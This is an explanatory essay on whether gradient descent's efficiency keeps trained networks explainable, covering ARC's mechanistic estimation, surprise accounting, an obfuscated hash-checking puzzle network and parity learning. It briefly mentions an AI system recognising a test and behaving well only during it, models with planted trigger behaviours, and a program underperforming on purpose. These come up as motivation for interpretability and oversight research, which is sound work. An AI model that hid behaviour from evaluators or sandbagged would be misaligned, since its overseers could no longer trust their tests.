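# Whether gradient descent's efficiency limits how obscure its solutions can be

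## Gradient descent, obscurity and explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A search procedure called gradient descent finds these weights by starting from random values and changing them a little at a time to reduce the program's errors on a set of examples. The resulting networks often work very well, but the people who ran the search usually can't explain why. They can look at every weight, but they see only numbers to multiply and add.

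A trained network is *obscure* if it takes a lot of effort to analyze relative to the effort of finding it. Gradient descent is an efficient search in which each step depends only on which small change would help immediately. One argument holds that a search this efficient can only find structure that takes about as little effort to explain. If so, trained networks should stay analyzable in principle, however large they grow. If the argument fails, training may produce networks that work for reasons no feasible analysis could recover.

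The answer matters for predicting what a trained network will do. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and observe the outputs, but this works badly for rare behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, gives an example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. The output then occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs, and estimating its frequency this way would take roughly that many runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* raises a second problem, that a highly intelligent system may recognize a test meant to tempt it and behave well during it. Predicting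 behavior from the weights would avoid both problems, if the weights allow it.

### How a training step works

A simple case is a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂. Its only training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6. Before training, the weights are set to random values, called the initialization. If these are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the network outputs 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, which is 2 too low.

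Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared error, here (4 − 6)² = 4. For a real network, the loss is an average over many examples.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes and the others stay fixed. In this example the slope for w₁ is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 × w₂ = −16, and the slope for w₂ is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 × w₁ = −8. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising w₁ lowers it faster. A training step subtracts a small fraction of each slope, say 0.01, from its weight. The new weights are 1.16 and 2.08, the output rises to about 4.83, and the loss falls from 4 to about 1.38.

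More steps of the same kind bring the weights to about 1.36 and 2.20, whose product is 3, and the loss to almost zero. If the weights had started at 2 and 1 instead, they would have ended at about 2.20 and 1.36. The two networks compute the same function with different weights. Any pair of weights with product 3 computes that function, and the initialization determines which pair training reaches.

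Large networks differ from this one mainly in scale. They have many layers of weights, and between the layers they usually apply a simple operation such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without such an operation, a stack of layers could do only what a single layer can. Computing all the slopes at once takes only a few times as much computation as running the network, even with billions of weights, which makes the search efficient.

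### Unreadable, unexplained, unexplainable

Someone who opens a file of trained weights will not understand it. People who complain about this mean different things, and the differences matter a lot for the argument.

A network may be merely *unreadable*, meaning that no person can follow what it does by looking at it. Almost every large trained network is unreadable, and this may never change. That wouldn't trouble the Alignment Research Center (ARC), because an algorithm would read the explanations it hopes for. These explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

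A network is *unexplained* if no known method can predict its behavior well from its weights. The term describes current knowledge, so a better method may later explain a network that is unexplained today. Little is known about how to make such predictions for trained networks. AIcrowd, which hosts ARC's estimation contest, calls producing such methods for trained networks "remarkably hard", and the contest starts with untrained networks that have random weights.

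The worrying case is the *unexplainable* network, whose behavior no efficient method could predict from the weights, now or later. Cryptographers have good reason to think that very similar programs exist. They study obfuscated circuits, which are programs built out of simple logic gates and rewritten to hide how they compute a function without changing the function itself. Enterprise Times' *Can a computer program be unintelligible yet still work* (2020) reported that Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and a third cryptographer had found a way to construct "indistinguishability obfuscation" from assumptions they described as well-founded.

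The guarantee is that if two programs of the same size compute the same function and one of them is obfuscated, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which one it was. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states a stronger guarantee, that no efficient observer can learn anything about the original algorithm beyond its input-output behavior. This is slightly too strong, because an older theorem shows that some functions have properties that every program for them reveals, but that nobody could efficiently discover just by running the program. The weaker guarantee is still a problem for understanding neural networks. A network can carry out any algorithm that a circuit can, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that if someone obfuscated a network's weights in this way, standard analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the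 worst case.

So someone can deliberately make a set of weights obscure. Whether gradient descent, which does not optimize for obscurity, ever produces similarly obscure weights is a separate question.

### A network designed as a puzzle

The simplest obfuscated program is a password check. A naive version stores the password and compares it with whatever the user types, so anyone who reads the code learns the password. A better version stores only the password's hash and compares it with the hash of what the user types. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, and it is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The better version behaves like the naive one except that, as *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes* points out, a wrong password passes if it has the same hash as the right one.

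The trading firm Jane Street built a neural network on this principle and published it as a puzzle. Solvers got the network with all its weights, one sample input ("vegetable dog", which gives 0) and a hint to start with the last two layers. The network outputs 0 for almost every input. Its designers made sure that nobody could find the exception by the usual method of working backwards through the layers with gradients.

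Jane Street's account follows one solver, a university student named Alex. He saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all the weights were whole numbers. The last two layers turned out to be an equality test. For a number v and a stored number x, they compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

which is 1 when v equals x and 0 for every other whole number. The network does this for 16 numbers in parallel, adds up the results and subtracts 15, so that the total is positive only if all 16 match. Everything before those layers had to be some calculation that turned the input text into 16 numbers.

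Identifying the calculation was much harder. Alex translated the network into a system of constraints and ran a solver on it, but the solver didn't finish. It still didn't finish after he merged redundant neurons, reducing their number from about 2 million to 75,000. He switched to a different kind of solver and reduced the problem to 20,000 variables, but got stuck again. Eventually he guessed that the designers, to make a good puzzle, had used a function that brute computation can't reverse. Hash functions are the standard example, and the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which also suggested a hash. He ran some text through the network, compared the 16 numbers with the output of several common hash functions, and found that MD5 matched.

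The target hash could be read directly from the second-to-last layer, but the only practical way to find a text with that hash was to guess. The designers had made guessing feasible by using two lowercase English words separated by a space, and had left hints about this format. Alex's first list, of the 10,000 most common words, was too short, but a longer list produced the answer. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent write-up, counts 2,721 layers of weights and gives the phrase as "bitter lesson", the title of a well-known essay on AI by Rich Sutton. Its search takes about a second but uses a word list drawn from that same essay, so the write-up is better evidence for the answer than for how hard it was to find.

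The designers hid two things in the weights, a mechanism and a password. One determined student worked out the mechanism in a matter of days, but the password was recovered only because it was easy to guess. If the designers had used a long string of random characters, then as far as anyone knows, no analysis of the weights would have recovered it. The case is good evidence that weights can hide information from people who have full access to them. It is not evidence that training produces such weights, because people designed these deliberately.

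Jane Street later ran a contest with models that contained planted behaviors, each activated by a particular trigger. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first of the main models. Nobody fully identified what was hidden in the other two.

### Deducing and sampling

Alex's explanation of the network was that it computes MD5. He concluded this because its output matched MD5 on the texts he tried. He had no proof, and the conclusion was false. The network gives a wrong hash on inputs of more than 32 characters, because its designers made a mistake in how it stores the length of the text. They didn't know about the mistake until he told them. He found its cause by tracing the computation through the layers.

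Testing a network on examples is called sampling. Its weakness, as Alex found, is that the result may not hold for inputs unlike those in the sample. The alternative is to deduce the network's behavior from its weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an account that makes this deduction possible an *explanation*. It may be huge, and only a machine may be able to read it. A *mechanistic estimate* is the resulting prediction, a number such as the network's accuracy or loss, deduced without running the network on sample inputs. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats explaining a network trained for low loss as the same thing as producing a mechanistic estimate of that loss.

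Suppose a network must pick one of ten answers. Without any analysis, a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy would be 10%, the rate for blind guessing. Sampling may show within a minute that the true accuracy is 95%, but deducing that figure requires finding whatever in the weights accounts for the other 85 percentage points.

The ban on samples only forbids generalizing from them, as an example from the Alignment Research Center shows. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits as input, which allows about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimate based on sampling would be 1. A strictly mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, which counts the hundred verified ones but keeps the predicted average of 0 for the other inputs, because nothing found in the network's structure links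 them to the hundred.

The mechanistic estimator can't answer 1 just because it has seen a hundred ones in a row. Those outputs show that something makes the network output 1, but without knowing what it is, we can't tell where the pattern might stop. This restriction may seem perverse, because if the network does always output 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimate is wildly wrong. But ARC is betting that a short explanation exists whenever such a pattern does, and the estimator can answer 1 once it has that explanation.

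The deduction that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants is closer to the way mathematicians guess than to proof. ARC has given up on proofs for large networks, for reasons it sets out in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A proof has to allow for the worst that every interaction between parts of the network could do, including the unimportant ones, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is worthless. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the basic step in this kind of guessing, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated until a relation between them is found, and then to revise the estimate.

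The main example is the twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. Nobody has proved this, but the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. So an estimate of this kind is always provisional, and how far to trust it depends on how hard people have looked for relations that would change it.

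Christiano and colleagues also apply the method to hash functions. They treat the inputs of every operation inside the function as independent, which makes each binary digit of the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. By that reasoning, a random text should satisfy Jane Street's network with a probability of about 1 in 2¹²⁸, since an MD5 hash has 128 binary digits. Sampling could not have established that figure, but someone who knows the mechanism can derive it in one line without knowing the password.

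The weak point here is that "mechanistic" has no exact definition. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a formal estimator of this kind should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center said it still had no clear definition, and used the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

### Counting surprise in bits

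If explanations can be crude or good, there has to be some way to score them. ARC's method is surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of calling a fair coin flip correctly, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. The score of an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out but could have gone otherwise, so a long-winded explanation does badly on it. The second part is how unlikely the behavior remains given the explanation, which is where a vague explanation does badly.

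The Alignment Research Center works through a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The top and bottom halves of the circuit both read all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads 256 times in a row, which is 256 bits of surprise.

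First, the final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE in three cases out of four. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since the gate might have been an AND. Each of the 256 results now has a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5, which reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits.

Each position in the top half is paired with a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 0.78. But checking the 15 pairs takes 1 bit each, which offsets nearly all of the gain.

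The last observation is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Together with the NOT pattern, this makes the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains. The seven pairs of gates add 7 more bits.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
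|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation is a proof, but it doesn't have to be. For a circuit that computes a hash function, the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect anyone to do better than treating the output as random. For a network that has memorized a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table is a good explanation if there is no shorter one. The scores depend on what one assumes is likely beforehand. The OR gate counts as 1 bit only if one assumes an AND was equally likely.

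To judge whether the circuit has a still better explanation, at 15 bits or 10, we need to know how much choice went into making it. Suppose someone generates 1,024 random networks and keeps the best. That is 10 bits of *selection*, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and it is enough to account for a one-in-a-thousand fluke. If the winner's performance still looks like a one-in-a-million fluke after the best available explanation, there are 20 bits of surprise and only 10 bits of selection to account for them, so the explanation must have missed something. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The circuit was made by drawing the top half at random, making the bottom half its negation and joining them with an OR. Given the top half, this recipe fixes 23 yes-or-no features of the rest, which matches the 23 bits in the table.

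The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore considers a trained network fully understood only when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the network. Researchers usually can't measure that selection exactly, but it can't exceed the number of bits used to store the weights. This limit is 64 bits for the two-weight network above, at 32 bits per weight. ARC believes it has met the standard for a network with ten weights, where its explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, though it is an informed guess that training applied about as much selection. The standard also rules out some explanations that predict perfectly. One can describe a ReLU network completely by dividing its inputs into regions and checking each one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a deep network, the checks would add far more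 bits of surprise than the weights contain.

The score doesn't account for the work of finding the explanation. An obfuscated circuit has a reasonably short explanation, which consists of the original program and a record of the choices made in rewriting it. Whoever did the rewriting could write this down at once, but everyone else has only the finished circuit and no efficient way to find the explanation from it. A network could therefore have an explanation that satisfies ARC's standard and still be obscure.

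## The argument that what is cheap to find is cheap to explain

Unlike obfuscation, training has no hidden steps. Anyone who watches a training run can record every weight before and after every step, and each step is small. The argument that trained networks should be explainable starts from this difference. It has three premises:

1. An efficient learner reaches its result by steps that depend only on local information. In gradient descent, this information is the slope of the loss for each weight.
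2. Each step adds a limited amount of structure to the network.
3. An analyst who follows the learner can account for each step at about the cost of making it.

If all three hold, someone can explain the finished network at a cost comparable to the cost of training it.

Premise 1 simply describes gradient descent. It also means that gradient descent can miss a good solution if no small change leads toward it.

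In premise 2, "limited" has to mean limited relative to the work that went into the step. One training step in a large model changes billions of weights, which may be a lot of structure, but computing billions of slopes also takes a lot of work.

Most of the doubt is about premise 3. A log of all the weight changes would take little work to keep, but it wouldn't make the network any easier to predict. To account for a step, the analyst has to revise an explanation until it predicts the changed network as well as it predicted the old one. Nobody has shown that this revision always takes about as much work as the step itself.

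The Alignment Research Center states this conclusion more formally. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm gets the same random numbers as the training algorithm, including the initialization, so it can follow the same run. A mechanistic estimator that uses the explanation must predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. If explaining takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which the center considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe. But the fixed multiple could be a million, which would make the result useless in practice. Even if a suitable explaining algorithm exists for each training algorithm, researchers would still have to invent it.

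### Three kinds of search

Paul Christiano, who heads the center, made the argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022). At the time, the center's plan had three parts: to define explanations formally, to find them for important behaviors, and to check whether a particular instance of a behavior happened for the reason the explanation gives. Christiano had some intuition for why the defining and the checking should be possible, but no simple story for why finding the explanations should be, and he called this the main technical risk.

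He began by observing that a formal definition would turn the problem into an ordinary search. If a program can score any proposed explanation, people can look for good explanations the way they look for good networks, by trying candidates and keeping those that score well. The two searches can then be compared, though finding a good explanation may still be hard.

The simplest hope is that an explanation is no larger than the network it explains. Christiano considers why the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in the output of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. An explanation might need up to 175 billion numbers of its own. A computer could search for it while gradient descent searches for the network.

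An exhaustive search tries every candidate, and the number of candidates depends only on their size. So if the explanation is no larger than the network, finding it this way takes no longer than finding the network.

A local search starts somewhere, tries random small changes, and keeps those that reduce the loss. Suppose the analyst has a good explanation of the network after step 100. Step 101 changes the network a little, so the explanation has to change too. Christiano's argument requires that the explanation never change more than the network does at any step, and not only that the finished explanation be small.

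He gave no separate argument for gradient descent, the case that matters most for real networks. He extrapolated from local search, writing that gradient descent is more complicated to analyze, but that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too.

### Why the explanation must come in small steps

Suppose a program is 40 bits long and is the only program of that length that does the job. An exhaustive search for it takes up to 2⁴⁰ trials, or about a trillion. Searching for an explanation of the same length takes no more trials than that, but if the explanation is 60 bits long, the search takes up to 2⁶⁰ trials, about a million times as many.

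Suppose that the program consists of four parts of 10 bits each, and that the loss falls whenever one more part is right. A local search can then find the parts one at a time. Each part takes up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trials, so the whole program takes at most 4,096. The program is still 40 bits long, but finding it this way takes hundreds of millions of times fewer trials than trying all 2⁴⁰ possibilities.

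| How the search finds the program | How the search finds the explanation | Trials for the program | Trials for the explanation | Explanation compared with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits at once | 40 bits at once | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁴⁰ | equal |
| 40 bits at once | 60 bits at once | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁶⁰ | about 1 million times |
| Four steps of 10 bits | Four steps of 10 bits | 4,096 | 4,096 | equal |
| Four steps of 10 bits | Two steps of 20 bits | 4,096 | about 2.1 million | 512 times |
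| Four steps of 10 bits | 40 bits at once | 4,096 | 2⁴⁰ | about 268 million times |

In the last three rows, the explanation is exactly as long as the program. The amounts of computation differ only because the explanation comes in larger pieces. Gradient descent's efficiency therefore limits what training can find, but it also lets training use so little computation that a search for explanations can match it only by taking equally small steps.

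Small steps are possible only if a partial explanation scores better than none, and the margin can be narrow. In the circuit with eight inputs, the NOT pattern lowered the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, and the large drop came only with the AND/OR pattern. If the NOT pattern had raised the total slightly, a search that keeps only improvements would have had to find both patterns together. Counting one yes-or-no choice per bit, finding all 22 bits at once takes about 4 million trials, compared with about 33,000 for finding 15 bits and then 7.

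### The reply about obfuscated circuits

Obfuscated circuits look like an obvious counterexample. The question came up when Joe Benton commented on Christiano's essay. Benton considered networks that can produce the same output by different mechanisms, and distinguished two things one might want for them. One is an efficient test that identifies which mechanism produced the output on a given input. The other is a general method for constructing such a test for any network.

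Christiano agreed that no general method could work from the network alone, because of obfuscated circuits. But he thought the argument still held, because finding the de-obfuscation is as easy as finding the obfuscated circuit, so if gradient descent can find the circuit, it can find the de-obfuscation too. He therefore weakened the requirement so that the method may also receive *advice*, or extra information about the network, as long as the advice is no harder to learn than the network itself. He added that this formulation wasn't exactly right.

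Whether the reply works depends on how the search reached the circuit. Suppose the clear program is 40 bits long, the rewriting involved 100 bits of random choices, and the resulting circuit is 10,000 bits long. Anyone who has the clear program and the random choices can redo the rewriting and confirm that it gives this circuit. An exhaustive search for this particular circuit would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ trials, while a search for the program and the choices together would take up to 2¹⁴⁰. Both searches are infeasible, but the second, which de-obfuscates the circuit, takes far fewer trials. An exhaustive search for any working program, trying shorter ones first, would find the clear one long before it reached an obfuscated one.

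The reply also applies to a local search that finds the clear program and then scrambles it in small steps. An analyst who watched from the beginning would have seen the clear program and could have recorded each change.

The difficult case is a local search that never passes through the clear program. Suppose small steps, each reducing the loss a little, lead from random weights to a working but scrambled circuit. A complete record of the run would then contain no clear program to copy. The 140 bits of de-obfuscation still exist, but the analyst may have to find them all at once, while the learner found the circuit in small pieces. The small number of bits doesn't help, as the last row of the table shows. Saying that the analyst can still keep up assumes premise 3, so the reply can't be used to defend that premise here.

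Factoring large numbers is a rough analogy. Someone who makes a 600-digit number by multiplying two 300-digit primes knows its factors. But someone can also pick a 600-digit number at random and quickly check that it isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal any factors. For most such numbers, no known method could find all the factors in a realistic time. So someone can find a number without ever computing its factors, and then the history of the search doesn't contain them.

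The analogy is imperfect because almost every random 600-digit number is composite, whereas a scrambled circuit that performs a difficult task is very unlikely to turn up at random. An efficient search could reach such a circuit only if partly finished versions already performed better than chance, and those improvements might help an analyst explain it. Known obfuscation methods don't settle the matter, because anyone who uses them must start with the clear program.

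The Alignment Research Center still relies on the same idea in its 2026 plans. It thinks someone could probably extract everything a model has learned by watching its training, though not from the finished weights. It concedes that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

### Gliders

Christiano himself found an exception to the idea that explanations are no larger than what they explain. It comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every time step, simple rules determine each cell's new state from its old state and those of its eight neighbors. Some patterns move across the grid. The best known is the *glider*, a group of five live cells that reappears after four time steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

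ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who can't see the game's grid and have only two sensors, A and B. The sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each detects whether its own cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces these readings. It turns out to work by filling a large grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and applying the rules of the game.

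Gliders cause the correlation by passing through A and then, 100 steps later, through B, since they travel the 25 cells between them at four steps per cell. An estimate that treats all cells as independent predicts no correlation. ARC gets a better estimate from the chance that a glider is present at the start, about 0.004% per cell. If little gets in its way, a glider on the right diagonal triggers both sensors, so the pattern should occur on about 0.004% of time steps. That is 40 times the first estimate, but still less than half the true rate. ARC expects that a bit more work, such as including gliders that form later, would improve the estimate.

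None of this appears in the rules, so the example is a problem for the simple version of the argument. Christiano puts the length of the rules at perhaps 200 bits, and imagines a correlation whose only explanation involves a particular pattern of 250 cells. Each cell is alive or dead, so the pattern takes 250 bits to specify. An exhaustive search for it would take 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as long as one for the rules. The pattern is a better example than gliders, which Christiano also describes as longer than the rules, because a glider fits in a square of nine cells and so needs at most nine bits.

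His repair is to include the compute used to run the model. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only because they turn up often while the model runs. At 0.004% per cell, a grid of a million cells would start with about 40 gliders. Someone who filled small patches at random and watched what happened could expect to see a glider after trying about 25,000 cells, a fortieth of the grid. The analyst can therefore search for the explanation separately, using less compute than a single run of the model.

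The same reasoning applies to the pattern of 250 cells. With a tenth of the cells alive, a typical pattern of that size would turn up by chance about once in 10³⁵ cells. On any grid that a computer could simulate, it would essentially never be there at the start, so it couldn't explain anything about the sensors. If it turned up more often because smaller debris tended to grow into it, an analyst who simulated random patches would see it form too. If training had placed it in the starting cells, the search for the model would already have included the computation needed to find it. Christiano's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it.

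The repair assumes that an analyst who sees the pattern can recognize it as the reason for the correlation. This is easy with gliders, because the analyst can watch them travel from one sensor to the other. But another pattern might appear constantly and still have an effect that is very hard to trace. Christiano acknowledged that his discussion skipped over many complexities. In 2022 ARC had neither a strong argument for the conjecture nor a clear counterexample to it.

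The case that worried Christiano most is the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a smaller number a, raising it to the power n and dividing by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. But a few composite numbers, such as 561, also pass for every choice of a. Efficient tests that catch these exceptions exist, but they are more complex, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. A learner might therefore find the Fermat test in a step too small to lead the analyst to a better one. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano hoped to describe a stronger test as a short modification of the weaker one, for example by specifying which parts of it to randomize. He gave a broader conjecture, that any two clearly distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, perhaps a 20% chance of being true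 in a form strong enough for ARC's purposes.

### Two bets

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, presents the argument as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which is close to what mathematicians call the no-coincidence principle. He thinks this is very likely true. The second, which he considers much riskier, is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than discovering it.

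"Not much harder" is looser than the bound Christiano proposed in 2022, and it rests on different evidence, from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Christiano hopes that gradient descent can likewise find explanations for what it discovers, once someone knows how to set up the search. But the history doesn't show that explaining a phenomenon is as easy as discovering it. People knew the fact behind the Fermat test for centuries before anyone had an efficient test without its exceptions.

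The comparison with mathematicians makes clear that the bet always pairs a discovery with an explanation found by the same kind of search. When a reader asked what it would mean to explain a chess program, Christiano answered that if the program were a neural network, gradient descent would have to learn the explanation. If people had written the program by hand, they would have to write the explanation by hand too, which he conjectured would not be much harder than designing the program.

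According to *Returning to ARC*, such an explanation should make it possible to estimate how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out many games. If the program played badly on purpose in some situations, the estimated chance of winning would drop there. People could use the explanation, through an algorithm, to answer precise questions, but it wouldn't teach them the rules of chess or how the program plays, and it would never produce the sentence "the program isn't trying". Christiano had already written in 2022 that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. So even if he wins both bets, people could predict trained networks much better but may understand them no better than they do now.

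One reader called the plan a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that a computer can efficiently solve any problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Most computer scientists believe this is false. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. He is betting only on finding explanations for things that some feasible search has already found, and the analyst can watch that search. This requires far less than an efficient method for every checkable problem.

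He gives the bet on finding less than a 50% chance of success. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals also include explaining models trained on real-world data and estimating behavior too rare to measure by sampling. He is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the center will find out within six to twelve months.

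## Whether gradient descent finds only what it can reach by visible steps

Premise 1 is literally true of gradient descent, but the argument also assumes something the premise doesn't quite state, that gradient descent finds only structure whose parts each lower the loss. In the example of the 40-bit program, each correct part did lower the loss, so the learner and the analyst could both find the parts one at a time. If gradient descent can also find structure that doesn't lower the loss until it is complete, the analyst may have no partial results to build on. Researchers can test whether it finds such structure by training networks on tasks where a partly correct solution doesn't lower the loss.

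### A task without partial credit

The standard task of this kind is *parity*. The input is a string of n bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones among k relevant bits is odd or even. The learner sees random strings with their correct answers and has to work out which bits are relevant.

Suppose the input has 50 bits and the relevant ones are bits 3, 17 and 41. A learner that predicts from bits 3 and 17 alone is right exactly half the time, because bit 41 is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it alone. Predicting from bits 3, 17 and 42 is no better. Only the complete set beats guessing, and it is always right. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, and a learner that tries one set after another may need to try them all. If the relevant set can be any size, there are 2⁵⁰ candidates, or about 10¹⁵.

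Parity is hard for gradient descent, but another algorithm can learn it efficiently. Each example gives one equation about which bits are relevant, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 60 examples are almost always enough to determine which of 50 bits are relevant, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for systems of linear equations.

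### Why large parities defeat gradient descent

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, put a number on the lack of partial credit. They write each bit as +1 or −1, which turns a parity into the product of the relevant bits. The correlation between two such functions is the average of their product over random inputs. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. The *cross-predictability* of a family of functions is the average squared correlation between two members F and F′ drawn at random:

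cross-predictability = E over F, F′ of (E over X of F(X) × F′(X))².

Two different parities have a correlation of 0, and a parity has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the cross-predictability of a family of parities is the chance of drawing the same one twice. That chance is 1 in 19,600 when the parity depends on 3 of 50 bits, and about 1 in 10¹⁵ when it can depend on any subset of the 50.

Cross-predictability matters because gradient descent in effect measures how well the current network, and slightly changed versions of it, correlate with the correct answers, then moves toward higher correlation. If the cross-predictability is tiny, any given network has almost no correlation with nearly all the possible targets. The slopes are then almost the same whichever parity is correct, and a minute amount of noise hides the difference. Abbe and Sandon proved that under these conditions gradient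 descent does no better than guessing on a random parity, unless the network or the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n. Their proof requires noise or a similar restriction, though the noise can be exponentially small. They claimed that exact training on single examples, from carefully chosen starting weights, can learn parities.

They also ran a small experiment in which a network had to determine whether the number of black squares in a 13 × 13 grid was odd, with each square black or white at random. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and was trained on 1,000 images. It learned the answers for those images but did no better than chance on new ones. The training images contained more than enough information to identify the rule, since Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 169 of them.

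Cryptographic functions are out of reach for the same reason. Cryptographers design functions with a secret key so that nobody without the key can distinguish the outputs from random bits. A key that is mostly right should be as useless as one that is entirely wrong, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. Gaussian elimination can learn parities, but no comparable method is known for these functions. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that if cryptography is possible at all, no efficient method can learn everything that an efficient program can compute. So training on examples is unlikely to produce a network that computes a hash, like Jane Street's.

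Most practical tasks probably give gradient descent more help than parity does. Abbe and Sandon suggest that the objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to have some correlation with the color of that pixel. Even one hint makes parity much easier. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that revealing one of three relevant bits leaves a parity with only two unknown bits. With 50 bits, that reduces the number of possible sets of relevant bits from 19,600 to 1,176.

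### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Gradient descent does learn parities when only a few bits are relevant. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen configurations of network on parities with 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits out of 10, 20 or 30. The configurations included ordinary ReLU networks of several widths, single neurons with unusual response curves, and networks that multiply several sums together. Each step followed the average slope over a fresh *batch* of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination of settings, with the best of four step sizes, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. A small transformer, the type of network used for language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

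The number of steps grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k. This is close to a theoretical limit for *statistical query* methods, which learn only from averages over all the examples, each known within some margin of error. Such methods need on the order of nᵏ queries to find k relevant bits, which for small k is about the number of candidate sets. The growth became steeper on larger inputs, so it was close to the limit only for small ones.

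For most of a typical run, the loss stayed flat and the network did no better than guessing. Then the error dropped to zero within a short time. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to think training was not a random search that eventually hit on the answer. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs finished much faster than usual. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples took about equally long. And if training were a random search, widening the network would be like running more searches at once and should shorten the time, but beyond a certain width the time stopped falling.

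What happens instead is easiest to see for a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Take as the loss the neuron's output times the correct answer, with a minus sign. Up to that sign, the slope for weight i is then the average of

correct answer × xᵢ,

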